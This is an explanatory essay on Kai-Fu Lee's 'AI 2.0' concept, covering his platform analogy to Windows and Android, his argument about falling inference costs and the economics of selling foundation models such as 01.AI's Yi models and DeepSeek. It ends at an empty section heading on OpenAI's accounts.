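# Kai-Fu Lee on "AI 2.0" and the economics of generative AI

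## What does Kai-Fu Lee mean by "AI 2.0"?

Kai-Fu Lee is a Taipei-born computer scientist and investor who runs the Chinese company 01.AI. Since March 2023 he has used the name "AI 2.0" for the period that began with generative AI, which is software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or computer code on request. The name refers to a technical change in how engineers build AI systems. Lee also makes an economic claim about AI 2.0, that it is a platform shift (a change in the technology on which developers build most applications) bigger than the arrival of the smartphone.

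Lee has worked in AI for about forty years. For his 1988 doctorate, he built what he says was the first large-vocabulary speech-recognition model, according to TIME's *Kai-Fu Lee* (2023), and he later held senior posts at Apple and Microsoft. He founded Microsoft's research laboratory in China in 1998, Google's Chinese business in 2005 and the venture-capital firm Sinovation Ventures in 2009, according to Tech Buzz China's *LEE Kai-Fu (李开复)* (2026). He founded 01.AI in 2023. Lee therefore invests in and sells the technology he promotes as "AI 2.0". In the talk where he set out the idea, he also listed the kinds of companies Sinovation wanted to fund.

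A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training is the long computation that sets them, in which the program predicts what comes next in a text and an algorithm adjusts the parameters when the prediction is wrong. Developers pay for training up front. Inference is the work the finished model does to answer a request, so its cost recurs with every request. Operators price inference by the token, which is about three quarters of an English word, so a 1,500-word memo is roughly 2,000 tokens. A foundation model is a large model trained broadly enough that people can adapt it to many uses, often by fine-tuning, a short further round of training on examples of the task. An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer publishes for anyone to download and run; Lee usually calls such models "open source".

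### From many models to one

Lee gave the talk on 14 March 2023 at Sinovation's Beijing headquarters. According to the account published by Sinovation Ventures (创新工场), AI 1.0 began with convolutional neural networks, which made computers good at recognising images. The technology beat people at some tasks but was difficult to use commercially. A company had to collect data on its own problem and pay people to label them, and the resulting model worked only for that problem. For example, a bank's model for reading cheques would not help a hospital read X-rays.

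Lee described these data sets and models as islands, and said AI 1.0 never had its Windows or Android, a common base that lets outsiders write applications cheaply. In his view, this is why most AI 1.0 companies lost money for years despite heavy research spending. Sinovation also counts ten AI 1.0 "unicorns", start-ups worth a billion dollars or more, among the companies it nurtured. A start-up can reach that valuation without making a profit, so a list of highly valued start-ups would not prove that AI 2.0 is different.

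In AI 2.0, developers train one foundation model on enormous amounts of unlabelled data and then adapt it to many tasks. Lee compared the training to a reader finishing nine chapters of a book, guessing the tenth, and checking the guess against the real chapter. After ten million books, the reader guesses well. Nobody has to label the data because the correct answer is already in the text. In Lee's account, generative AI is only the first hit application. He expected the same method to work on speech, video, sensor readings and DNA, and to extend from generating content to making predictions and decisions.

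Saying that AI 2.0 needs "no labels" slightly overstates the change. Lee told the Economic Club of New York (2024) that labelling data had become the biggest source of new routine work, and that his company hired people with the equivalent of good SAT scores to do it. They read two answers to a complex question and judge which is better and why. A developer can build a foundation model from unlabelled text, but still has to pay for human judgement to make it useful. Each customer used to pay for its own labelling, whereas now one developer pays for work that benefits every customer. That saving is enough to support Lee's economic argument.

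### Three stages and some limits

Lee expected AI 2.0 to spread in three stages, ordered largely by how serious a mistake would be. First, people would work with AI. A writer or designer would describe the article or picture they wanted, then select from the results and correct them. Next, AI would partly automate fields that tolerate errors, such as advertising, online shopping, search and game production. Full automation would come last, in fields that do not tolerate errors, and would include AI doctors and AI teachers.

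In a May 2026 speech, Lee described AI turning from an assisting tool into a "super employee" that plans and carries out work, and forecast that AI would eventually write 99% of code (Huanqiu, *李开复给CEO划重点*, 2026). In December he said that language models and agents (programs that use a model to take actions as well as answer questions) had advanced faster than he had predicted (Ganglani, *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40% of jobs*, 2026).

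Programming fits Lee's 2023 ordering badly. It was not on his list of error-tolerant fields, and a bug can be very expensive. It probably adopted AI early because a computer can run and test the code, which suggests that the ease of catching a mistake matters as well as the harm it does. In a summer 2026 talk, Lee also argued that AI cannot bear responsibility, since nobody can fire it or cut its pay, so responsibility has to stay with a human, according to Techsauce's *The first AI Native from Dr. Kai-Fu Lee* (2026). Better models will not remove this obstacle to full automation, so even an AI doctor accurate enough to meet his 2023 standard would need somebody to answer for it.

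In March 2023, Lee described several limits of AI 2.0. A model compresses its training data into abstractions and cannot store them all, so it sometimes produces confident nonsense, and it cannot tell true from false. Training costs were rising, which favoured rich technology companies and made it hard for start-ups and universities to build competitive models. Lee also said that AI 2.0 did not mean the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. He listed creativity, strategic thinking, common sense across fields and empathy among the things AI 2.0 could not fully copy. By September he was less cautious about AGI, telling TIME that "by some measures, we've already achieved it".

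Despite his warning about rich companies, Lee started a model company within weeks. Sinovation (创新工场, 2023) announced the name 01.AI that summer, after three months of preparation. The company had a few dozen core staff, was testing a model with around ten billion parameters, and planned to reach 30 to 70 billion. It chose to train its own foundation model, arguing that a firm that relies on another company's model lets that company limit what it can achieve.

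### The platform argument

The same announcement holds the claim that made "AI 2.0" more than a label. Windows spread the PC, Lee said, and Android gave rise to the mobile internet's ecosystem; AI 2.0 would create a platform opportunity ten times bigger than the mobile internet. Spelled out, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. One foundation model can serve many tasks.
2. Developers can therefore build applications more cheaply, because they need not gather data and train a model for each.
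3. Those applications replace or rewrite existing software and the interfaces through which people use it.
4. So the opportunity exceeds the mobile internet's, by a factor of ten.

The best-supported step in Lee's argument is that one model can serve many tasks, which few people would now dispute. He has since qualified it for companies. In *对话李开复*, an interview with Song (宋思杭, 2026), he compared a model to a very clever new graduate who knows nothing of how the firm works. Another step is that applications become cheaper to build, and he said in the same interview that turning a demonstration into a usable custom product might take a day, a week or a month or two. That estimate comes from his own sales experience, but there is little doubt that applications are getting cheaper to build. Rivals can build them cheaply too, and he concedes that agents are easy to copy.

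The rewriting of existing software has been slower than Lee expected. His test for an "AI-first" application is whether it stops working when the AI is removed, as Uber would without the phone's location. In February 2024 he had "no doubt" that within two years the ten or twenty most used mobile apps would include no non-AI apps. In February 2026, WhatsApp, YouTube and Instagram were still among the most used apps in the world. All three have added AI features, but a person can send a WhatsApp message without a language model, so the forecast failed by Lee's own test. He has adjusted his view. According to a summary of his February 2026 dialogue with the scholar Jiang Changjian, Lee (2026), in *Changjian JIANG in Conversation with Kaifu LEE*, there are fewer openings for consumer software start-ups in China than expected.

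### Ten times what?

Lee gave no unit or date for the tenfold figure, and his baseline changed. In July 2023 it was the mobile internet. Seven months later, in New York, he said AI was "ten times bigger than everything that's happened in the past". He called this self-evident from a comparison of slogans: a PC on every desktop, computing anywhere, superintelligence in every app. He also quoted the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz's view that the value lies somewhere in the very wide range between all software and all human endeavour.

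The charitable reading of the tenfold claim is that it refers to revenue or total economic value. There is a decent argument for this, since the world spends far more on wages than on software and AI competes for some of those wages. The claim cannot refer to users, because more than half of humanity already uses the mobile internet. By 2026 Lee was more specific about what would grow. Techsauce reports him as saying that GDP could become five to ten times larger. This is still hard to test without a date, because an economy growing at 3% a year becomes five times larger in about 54 years and ten times larger in about 78, even without a platform shift.

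Generative AI is well ahead of where the mobile internet was in users at a similar age. By Lee's figures, ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, compared with nine for TikTok, the previous record holder. Apple needed over three years to sell 100 million iPhones. But an iPhone cost hundreds of dollars, while a ChatGPT account was free. Some of AI's speed also comes from the older platform, as Lee now lists the existing internet and mobile internet among the reasons AI spreads so fast.

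Revenue looks much closer, depending on what one counts. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, three years after ChatGPT's launch. Apple's sales of the iPhone and related products were about $25 billion in its 2010 financial year, three years after the iPhone's launch. If handsets count as part of the mobile internet, the two companies' sales were about level at the same stage. If only applications count, AI is far ahead, since Apple had paid app developers about $1 billion in total by mid-2010. AI has a tenfold lead only in the second comparison, and neither comparison covers a whole industry.

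In an August 2026 People's Daily article, *靠什么赢在AI时代* (李, 2026), Lee pointed to three new Chinese companies, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu, each worth more than 100 billion yuan (roughly $14 billion). The valuations are large for such young firms. But all three make models, whereas the mobile internet proved itself as a platform through companies such as Uber and WhatsApp, which made neither phones nor operating systems. Lee's closest example of that kind of company comes from China's short-drama business, where he says every studio founded in the previous three months was built around AI video. Gains among established companies are less consistent. Lee cites a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten used AI and 39% saw a substantial financial return.

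### Is a language model like Windows?

A more serious problem with the analogy than its arithmetic is that language models are often easier to switch than operating systems. A program written for Windows calls functions that exist only in Windows, so moving it elsewhere means rewriting much of it. Developers also stay for the users, who stay for the programs. Android keeps its developers in much the same way. A language model takes in text and returns text, so a company can often redirect its requests to another model, rerun its tests and adjust the instructions that the new model handles differently. That takes work, especially if the company has fine-tuned the old model, but it seldom requires a rewrite.

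Lee's own conduct is evidence here. In 2023 Sinovation warned that foreign suppliers of open models might shut off access, start charging heavily or block whole regions. By November 2025, in a Bloomberg interview carried by Tencent News (*彭博社专访李开复*, 2025), Lee was advising start-ups to build applications on the big companies' foundation models. *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 01.AI now fine-tunes open-weight models. Lee's stated reason was money, but his advice is much safer to follow if suppliers are easy to change, and no supplier can withdraw an open-weight model that a company has already downloaded.

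Windows made software cheaper to write and gave Microsoft a hold over the developers who wrote it. Foundation models clearly lower the cost of writing software too, but it is doubtful that they give their makers a similar hold over developers. Lee's argument that applications will multiply still stands, because applications can be cheap to build without developers being locked in. But there is less reason to hope that the maker of a model will inherit Microsoft's position.

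A good reply on Lee's behalf is that the platform may be the layer between the model and the user. 01.AI's 2023 plan already included middleware and developer tools alongside the model. At a July 2026 product launch, covered by The Paper's *李开复：AI迈入决策时代* (2026), Lee described the model as the "brain" of a larger system. The system also includes an ontology (a structured map of the company's business), an engine that supplies the model with current operating data, and an operating system that controls what each agent may do and records what it did. Even if a customer could replace the model over a weekend, the rest of the system could still be hard to move.

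This seems right as far as it goes, and it justifies the word "platform", but it gives less support to the comparison with Windows. Windows gained its enormous ecosystem because anyone could write a program for it and sell it to every Windows user. One company's ontology describes only that company. It may tie a customer to a supplier for years, as business software has long done, without attracting many outside developers. To attract them, the layer would have to be common to many companies and open to other people's applications. Lee's claim that managers' problems are much alike across industries is at best a first step toward showing that this is possible.

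### The term in 2026

Lee still uses the phrase, mostly about companies. In the February text *Jiang Changjian in Conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (Lee, 2026), he credited AI 2.0 with the past year's upheaval and called 2026 the first year in which businesses deploy teams of agents. In June he told Song that in the AI 2.0 era customisation may be a condition of reaching scale. This sounds like a reversal, since he had criticised AI 1.0 for requiring bespoke work for each client. The two positions are compatible if everyone shares the expensive foundation model and agents can quickly write the custom software. Even so, his emphasis has moved a long way from a platform on which anyone can build anything.

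Lee's book *AI Native* (Lee, 2026; ebook September, hardcover November) moves the idea further by making the firm the unit of analysis. In effect, his old test for an AI-first app becomes a test for a whole company. An AI-native company is one reorganised around agents, with the chief executive in charge of the change. In *Why Almost Every Corporate AI Transformation Fails* (Lee, 2026), Lee complains that businesses use a very capable technology on their least important problems. Neither the publisher's description of *AI Native* nor his August article in People's Daily uses the term "AI 2.0".

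All of this still fits the technical definition of 2023, in which one broadly trained model is adapted to many tasks, but the economic claim has changed. In 2023 Lee compared AI to the PC and the smartphone. The publisher now presents AI as more than "another technology cycle", and in People's Daily Lee compares it to steam and electricity, with AI turning intelligence into something a business can call up and copy at will. The book's central question is what happens when human thinking, the most expensive thing companies buy, becomes "practically free". That argument requires the cost of running models to keep falling, but it doesn't require a Windows-like platform or lock-in.

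## Why does he think the cost of running models decides which products succeed?

Lee made this argument most fully in late November 2024, at a business summit in Beijing. He said high cost was the biggest bottleneck for people building AI applications, according to KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee on AI's next frontier*. He thought an application becomes viable when the model is good enough for the job and each use costs less than it earns, and that models were improving and getting cheaper so quickly that founders should plan around next year's model and price. Founders who start too early may run out of money, but they miss the opportunity if they wait too long.

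Investors often ask whether a start-up has product-market fit, meaning that enough people want and keep using its product to make expansion worthwhile. Lee thought this test belonged to the mobile internet era, when serving one more user cost very little. Inference costs recur with every request, so a popular free AI product can lose more money as it grows. In May 2024 he therefore added technology and cost to the test and called it "TC-PMF", as Pandaily's *01.AI Releases A Trillion Parameter Closed-Source Large Model ‘Yi-Large’* reported. He said falling inference costs made it a "moving target" and 100 times harder than ordinary product-market fit. At an online press briefing a week later, which Song (宋) recorded, he compared it to a seesaw between how strong the product's technology needs to be and whether its maker can afford it.

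Lee counted productivity tools, which people pay for, among the products that had already passed the test. A free product that builds an audience first and looks for revenue later has a harder time, because the company has to pay to run the model for every question in the meantime.

### The one-dollar search

Lee used an AI search engine as his example of the harder case. He put GPT-4's 2023 price at $75 per million tokens and said each query might have cost $1. At that price, $1 buys about 13,300 tokens, or 10,000 words. A single query could use that many because the model may read several web pages before it answers. Yi-Lightning, the model 01.AI released in October 2024, cost $0.14 per million tokens, so the same query would cost about 0.2 cents.

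An example shows what Lee meant by timing a product to the fall in costs. Suppose that each search earns two cents from advertising, and that the product breaks even when the model's price is $1.50 per million tokens. If the price starts at $75 and falls tenfold a year, it reaches $1.50 after about 20 months. A founder who needs a year to build the product should start about eight months in, when the price is still around $15 and every search would lose 18 cents. A founder who starts at once will launch when the price is $7.50 and lose eight cents a search, or $80,000 a day on a million searches.

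The $75 figure is a real price for the more expensive of two versions of GPT-4. OpenAI's *Language models* price list has the standard version at $30 per million tokens of input (what the model reads) and $60 per million of output (what it writes). The "32K" version, which accepted longer texts, cost twice as much. Microsoft charged the same rates from April 2023. With three input tokens for every output token, the average price per million tokens is $75 for the 32K version and $37.50 for the standard version. Lee probably used this mix, because in December he quoted OpenAI's newer GPT-4o at $4.40 on a 3:1 ratio (Sun, 2024, *AGI Likely to Occur in Seven Years, Says 01.Ai Founder Lee*). The higher price suits his search example, since a 13,300-token query would exceed the standard version's limit of about 8,000, but it doubles the starting price for shorter requests.

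This affects his headline claim that costs had dropped 500-fold in 18 months. A fall from $75 to $0.14 is about 540-fold, but a fall from $37.50 is about 270-fold. Much of the fall also comes from changing supplier. GPT-4o was 17 times cheaper than GPT-4's long-context version, and Yi-Lightning was about 30 times cheaper again. Still, an outside estimate from the research group Epoch AI broadly supports Lee's claim. It found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, or about 250-fold over 18 months. Epoch's estimates for other tasks and performance levels ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, so no single number describes the period well.

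### What Yi-Lightning cost

Lee presented Yi-Lightning as proof that a small company could push prices down without selling at a loss. He described its price of 0.99 yuan per million tokens as the cost plus a small margin, according to TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese company trained GPT-4 rival with just 2,000 GPUs* quotes him putting the inference cost at 10 cents per million tokens.

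The 10 cents is what 01.AI said it spent to run the model, and the 14 cents is what developers paid. Tom's Hardware compared the 10 cents with the prices other companies charge and concluded that 01.AI's figure was about a thirtieth of theirs. But those prices include the other companies' margins, so the comparison is weak evidence of who ran models more efficiently.

Part of the saving came from a cache, which stores results that the system may need again. When a model reads a request, its chips compute intermediate results for each token. If many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's instructions to its customer-service bot, the operator can save those results and load them from memory instead of repeating the work on graphics processors (GPUs), which are more expensive. In the December conversation that Sun reported, Lee said that shifting work from computation to storage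 could perhaps triple the speed. If the same machines produce three times as many tokens, a company can earn three times the revenue or cut its price to a third. The benefit depends on repetition, so a bot that always consults the same manual should gain more than a search engine that reads new pages for every query.

01.AI also designed the model around the memory of the machines that would run it. Lee called this vertical integration and compared it to Apple's control of the iPhone. This approach is a reasonable way to lower costs, though other model makers can also use caches.

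Lee said 01.AI trained the model on 2,000 GPUs in a month and a half for just over $3 million, which is roughly $1.40 for each of about 2.2 million GPU-hours. That rate could cover electricity and six weeks' rent or wear on the chips, but not the price of buying them. Tom's Hardware objected that 2,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost $6 million. The correct total is $60 million, which makes the objection much stronger, although 01.AI did not disclose which chips it used.

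Lee also told TMTPost that $3–4 million was the cost of one "production run" of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. The figure therefore excludes earlier experiments and failed attempts, and almost certainly salaries, since 01.AI had somewhat under 100 people working on models and infrastructure that May. Training costs could still affect what developers pay. If 01.AI kept four cents per million tokens, as Lee's two figures imply, it would have to sell 75 trillion tokens to recover $3 million.

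The company's prices show how quickly the market was moving. In May 2024, 01.AI launched its earlier model Yi-Large at 20 yuan per million tokens, according to KrASIA's launch coverage. Five months later, it charged about a twentieth as much for Yi-Lightning. Lee gave no running cost for Yi-Large, so it is unclear how much of the price difference came from better engineering and how much from a thinner margin.

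He had defended the earlier price when Chinese rivals were cutting theirs. At the briefing that Song (宋) recorded, he said that Tesla does not lower its prices because another brand sells cheaper cars, and "we are Tesla". He also asked whether it made much difference if a million tokens cost ten-odd yuan or only a few. This seems to conflict with his November claim that cost was the biggest bottleneck, but he was talking about customers with demanding applications who need the best model. He accepted that price might matter in fields where it is hard to make money. The distinction is sensible, and it narrows his argument. Running costs can decide whether a free search engine succeeds, but they matter much less to a professional tool that earns several dollars per use.

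### Did prices fall tenfold a year?

At the same briefing, Lee said the industry could expect inference costs to fall about tenfold a year. He repeated the figure in December and said 01.AI was aiming for 30- to 40-fold. The industry forecast has held up well. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

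In an earlier study, *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found a somewhat slower fall. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price, then estimated how the cost of reaching a fixed score changed. Among the models that offered the best value, that cost fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and late 2025. Lee's forecast was very good for a round number given in a press briefing, since it is at the top of that range and a little below Roodman and Bye's estimate.

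The average combines fast early price drops with slower later ones, which matters for his advice. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competition removes it. A founder whose product depends on something models learned to do last month can therefore plan on a steep fall in price, but one who has already waited two years for an ability to become affordable should expect a much smaller drop in the coming year.

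The evidence is also thinner for work than for exams. Gundlach and colleagues had only 21 price observations for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software bugs, and their margin of error included the possibility of no progress. A reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's article wrote that finished work also involves retries, checks and a person's sign-off, and expected the total price to fall more slowly. That seems likely, because falling token prices do not reduce the cost of a person's time.

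Some of the price decline may also be less permanent than a technical improvement. To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which should sell close to the cost of running them because many companies compete to host them. After removing the fall in hardware prices, they attributed about a threefold yearly decline to better algorithms. The rest came from cheaper chips and competition. Gordon (2026) writes in *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* that Chinese AI companies are willing to give up profit margins to win customers. A founder benefits from a low price whatever its cause, but a supplier that gives up its margin today can raise the price later.

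### Cheaper tokens, larger bills

The main objection to Lee's argument is that customers often want the best model, which has stayed expensive, rather than last year's ability at a lower price. According to Gordon, a million output tokens in July 2026 cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable, nearly 60 times the price of about $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. OpenAI's own prices range even more widely, from $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna to $50 for GPT-6 Astra, according to the price tracker CloudPrice. In 2023, GPT-4 cost $60 in its standard version and $120 in its long-context version. OpenAI's top price has therefore fallen by a little more than half in three years, although the model is much better.

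The table shows the cost of running Lee's example search query. It assumes the query uses 13,300 tokens and, for OpenAI's models, three input tokens for every output token.

| Model | Price per million tokens | Cost of the query |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 32K (2023) | $75.00 | $1.00 |
| Yi-Large (May 2024) | $2.70 | 3.6 cents |
| Yi-Lightning (October 2024) | $0.14 | 0.2 cents |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | $20.00 | 27 cents |
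| GPT-6 Luna (2026) | $0.20 | 0.3 cents |

A search engine that earns two cents a query can run on Luna but not on Astra. Lee's advice therefore works for a product that needs a fixed level of ability, but is less useful for one whose customers will leave as soon as a rival offers a smarter model.

The number of tokens per task has also grown. Reasoning models generate long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and agents may call a model many times to finish one job. A chatbot answer of 1,000 output tokens would cost six cents at GPT-4's price of $60 per million. An agent task that uses 200,000 output tokens would cost 17 cents at DeepSeek's price and $10 at Fable's. Even at DeepSeek's price, which is almost 70 times lower per token than GPT-4's, the agent task would cost nearly three times as much as the chatbot answer.

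Gundlach and colleagues found this effect. The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell quickly, but the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose because newer models were larger and produced longer reasoning. Running SWE-bench Verified on some models cost thousands of dollars. This is probably the best available evidence on cost per task, though researchers who test models have more reason than most companies to use the most expensive ones.

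Lee anticipated part of the problem in December 2024, when he warned that reasoning could stretch a five-second answer to minutes or even an hour, making a model useless for most purposes. His remedy was a very fast base model. If reasoning makes a model 20 times slower, a three-second answer takes a minute, but a 0.3-second answer takes only six seconds. Reasoning also multiplies the cost, since 20 times as many tokens cost about 20 times as much.

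The evidence on what companies spend on AI is less complete. Gordon writes that American companies are adopting Chinese models to control "spiraling AI budgets", and that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase halved its AI spending by moving more staff to two of them, Kimi and GLM. Spending by model makers has certainly risen. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. That bill includes training, so it does not show what customers pay.

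Larger AI bills do not necessarily contradict Lee's argument. Economists use the term "Jevons paradox" for cases where a resource becomes cheaper to use and people end up spending more on it, and CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* applies it to AI. Higher spending is not a problem for a company that buys ten times as much AI because each use is profitable, but it is a problem if each task costs more and earns the same. Lee's rule that a use must cost less than it earns covers both cases if the founder measures the cost of a finished task. Lee forecast the price of a million tokens, which has become a poor proxy for that cost.

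### Who collects the revenue?

If running costs decide which products survive, falling prices should eventually leave more money for applications. So far, chip makers have taken most of the revenue. An industry analysis on BestHub estimated yearly AI revenue in April 2024 at about $90 billion, with about $75 billion going to chips and roughly $15 billion to cloud services and applications together. It found the same order in early 2026, with chips taking most of the revenue and profit and applications the smallest share. These rough estimates fit Lee's complaint in November 2024 that building ever-larger models would mainly benefit the chip maker Nvidia.

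Margins are just as uneven. Nvidia keeps about 75% of its data-centre revenue after the direct cost of what it sells, while generative AI applications keep between 0% and 30%, according to Summify's summary of a spring 2026 Stanford course. The course's explanation is essentially Lee's, that each user of an AI product costs money to serve. The course also estimated that consumer applications such as ChatGPT earn about $10 per user per year, compared with about $100 for Google's parent company, Alphabet. Ten of Lee's long searches a day would use up almost all of that $10 at GPT-6 Luna's price. Ordinary chat questions are usually much shorter, but heavy users of a free product can still be unprofitable even on a very cheap model.

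But running the model is only one of a product's expenses, and by late 2024 it was sometimes a small one. Lee told TMTPost that some Chinese competitors were paying over 30 yuan to acquire each user, up from ten-odd yuan, and that many of those users soon left. Thirty yuan would have bought about 2,300 of his long searches on Yi-Lightning, so a user who made ten a day and quit after a week would have cost less than one yuan to serve. Lee told founders to check retention and acquisition costs before they expanded, so he knew that a cheap model was not enough. But he also expected falling inference costs to produce a wave of popular consumer applications in 2025, with China especially well placed. Prices fell about as fast as he forecast, but by February 2026 he saw fewer openings for Chinese consumer start-ups than expected. One likely reason is that cheaper models helped established companies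 as much as they helped start-ups.

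## Can a company make money by selling foundation models?

Lee's answer has changed since 2024, and so has his company's business. In November 2024 he gave rough estimates of training costs, which KrASIA published: $100 million for GPT-4, then perhaps $1 billion for GPT-5, $10 billion for GPT-6 and $100 billion for GPT-7. He still believed in the scaling law, the observation that models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power, but in his view each gain now cost ten times as much as the last and impressed people less. He thought OpenAI might keep increasing its spending but most companies should not, and he said Chinese technology giants did not usually spend such sums on an uncertain result.

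The training cost per user depends on how many people use the model. A $1 billion training run costs $2 per user if the model has 500 million users, and $1,000 per user if it has a million. At $10 billion, even a company with 500 million users has to recover $20 from each. That is two years' revenue if a consumer application earns about $10 per user per year, as the Stanford course estimated. Lee similarly said in March 2025 that only "hundreds of millions of users" could justify pre-training a model, and that Alibaba, Google, DeepSeek and ByteDance qualified but "the rest of us can't", according to The Decoder. He also did not think a smaller company could survive by selling the model itself to businesses. He had told the November summit that the dream of selling models for big money had faded a year and a half earlier.

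### The case against OpenAI

Lee made his strongest attack on OpenAI's business in a Bloomberg interview on 20 March 2025, and 01.AI published the transcript. DeepSeek had released its R1 reasoning model two months earlier. Lee said that OpenAI had spent $7 billion on operations in 2024, while DeepSeek "probably" ran on 2% of that, or about $140 million. He added that DeepSeek gave its model away, that even its rivals would admit it was nearly as good as theirs, and that its founder had enough money to fund this indefinitely. Lee concluded that a 1% difference in quality mattered less than whether OpenAI's model was "even sustainable", and that open source would win.

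The argument also depends on customers leaving a slightly better product for a free one. Lee's evidence was that he had met many people who had cancelled their ChatGPT subscriptions. Free models are a real threat to a $20 subscription but a weaker one to OpenAI's sales to companies, because a company that downloads a free model still has to pay for the chips and engineers to run it.

The premise that DeepSeek's founder can fund it indefinitely also looks weaker now. By July 2026 DeepSeek was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to 信報's *IPO丨AI六小虎零一萬物謀明年香港上市*. Companies list for many reasons, but a company with that kind of funding would have less need to.

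### Did DeepSeek run on 2%?

The best-known figure for DeepSeek's spending is much lower than Lee's. According to Fortune (2025), DeepSeek said it trained V3, the model on which it built R1, for less than $6 million. Like 01.AI's figure for Yi-Lightning, that sum covers only the final training run and excludes the cost of buying chips. OpenAI rented most of its computing power in 2024, so its bills already included the cost of the chips. A fair comparison must therefore include the cost of DeepSeek's chips too.

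In January 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the servers available to DeepSeek had cost about $1.6 billion and that running them would cost a further $944 million. Spread over four years, that is roughly $640 million a year, or 9% of the $7 billion Lee gave for OpenAI. This is an outsider's estimate, and DeepSeek shared the servers with High-Flyer, its founder's hedge fund, so its own share was probably lower. OpenAI's total was probably higher than Lee said. CNBC reported in September 2024 that the company expected to lose about $5 billion that year on revenue of $3.7 billion, which implies costs of about $8.7 billion. Even so, 2% looks several times too low.

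Lee's other figures also suggest that part of the gap he described was a difference in size. In the same interview, he said DeepSeek had made computing five to ten times cheaper, which would bring its cost to 10–20% of OpenAI's for the same work. To get down to 2%, DeepSeek must also have done only a tenth to a fifth as much work. It very likely did, since ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users at the end of 2024 and DeepSeek had not yet released its phone app. In December 2026, Lee gave Nikkei a more cautious figure, saying DeepSeek had built a model that covers nine-tenths of uses at 5–10% of Anthropic's cost, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

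The correction weakens his argument but doesn't refute it, because a rival that spends a tenth as much and gives its model away is still a serious problem for a company that has to charge for its own.

### The kernel and the operating system

When the Bloomberg interviewer called AI "commoditized", meaning that suppliers are so alike that they compete mainly on price, Lee replied that the foundation model was a commodity but AI was not. He compared the model to a kernel, the core of an operating system, which manages the computer's memory and processor time and is never seen by users. Kernels are more or less a commodity, Lee said, yet Microsoft makes "a ton of money" from Windows. 01.AI would build the equivalent of Windows and use DeepSeek as the kernel. In practice this meant software that connects the model to a company's databases and gives its staff an interface.

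The distinction is good, but Microsoft is an odd example of it because the company owns the Windows kernel and does not let rivals build on it. 01.AI was more like a company that sells software built on Linux, whose kernel is free to everyone. Such companies can make money, but any competitor can start from the same kernel, so the profit has to come from better software, better service or customers who find it hard to leave.

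Lee also thought the winner among model makers could do very well. In most markets, he said, the winner makes a fortune, the runner-up breaks even and "everyone else" dies. He added that it is hard to make money from the underlying model, but that a winner has many ways to earn it. He gave ByteDance as an example, because it has more customers than anyone else to spread the cost over, and more ways to earn from them. His view is consistent with calling models a commodity if the winner's money comes from something other than the model.

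### From "unsustainable" to the iPhone

By November 2025 Lee was defending OpenAI's spending. He told Bloomberg that most of it was "for future revenues", and that two-, three- or fivefold growth over the next three years could justify it, according to the transcript in *Kai-Fu Lee on China-US AI Race*. He described the American approach as a winner-take-all bet on reaching AGI first. As an investor, he still preferred the Chinese approach, because companies like Alibaba and ByteDance spend far less and can pay for their models out of other businesses.

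Lee explained the bet in an interview carried by 网易 (NetEase). An investor who believes that the first company to build AGI will be worth $50 trillion can regard $50 billion as cheap. On those numbers, a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning is enough to break even, before allowing for the wait or for later investors' shares, so investors can keep believing in the bet despite very large losses. But the bet depends on a single winner, and Lee pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each expect to be it. In Capgemini's *Open vs. closed AI models*, from 2026, he called the idea that one AGI company will crush all the others unlikely but not impossible. If several companies build AGI within months of each other, the $50 trillion prize disappears and they have to make money as ordinary businesses do.

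Lee now thinks companies might make money by selling foundation models. He told Capgemini that American companies could repeat the cycle that entrenched Windows, in which revenue pays for a better product, which brings in more revenue. He mainly compared the market to phones, where Apple may earn more profit than all the Android manufacturers together but Android has far more users. Chinese models can cost a sixth to a tenth as much as American ones, so they should spread more widely in poorer countries. He repeated the comparison to Bloomberg in September, saying that Chinese AI would be the Android of people who cannot afford an iPhone, according to ifeng's account. In November he said that American companies had good reasons to spend more, such as attracting the best researchers and giving them enough computing power to experiment, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘Chinese companies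 are born to make money’*.

Lee's view changed greatly between March 2025 and 2026. In March 2025 he expected open source to win and thought OpenAI might not last. In 2026 he expected open-source models to win the users and closed models to make the profits. He still thinks cheap Chinese models will spread, but no longer suggests that they will ruin the expensive American ones.

The phone comparison probably makes both sides look better off than they are. Apple made money on each iPhone it sold, whereas OpenAI still spends much more than it earns. Google could afford to give Android away because phones brought it search advertising and a share of app sales. Alibaba's cloud business and ByteDance's advertising can support their models in the same way. A company that only makes models has no such business, and anyone with enough chips can host its open-weight model without paying it. Lee insists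 that Chinese firms will find a way to make money, as Pinduoduo and Meituan did after similar doubts. Perhaps they will, but Pinduoduo and Meituan were not giving their main product to competitors.

### OpenAI's accounts

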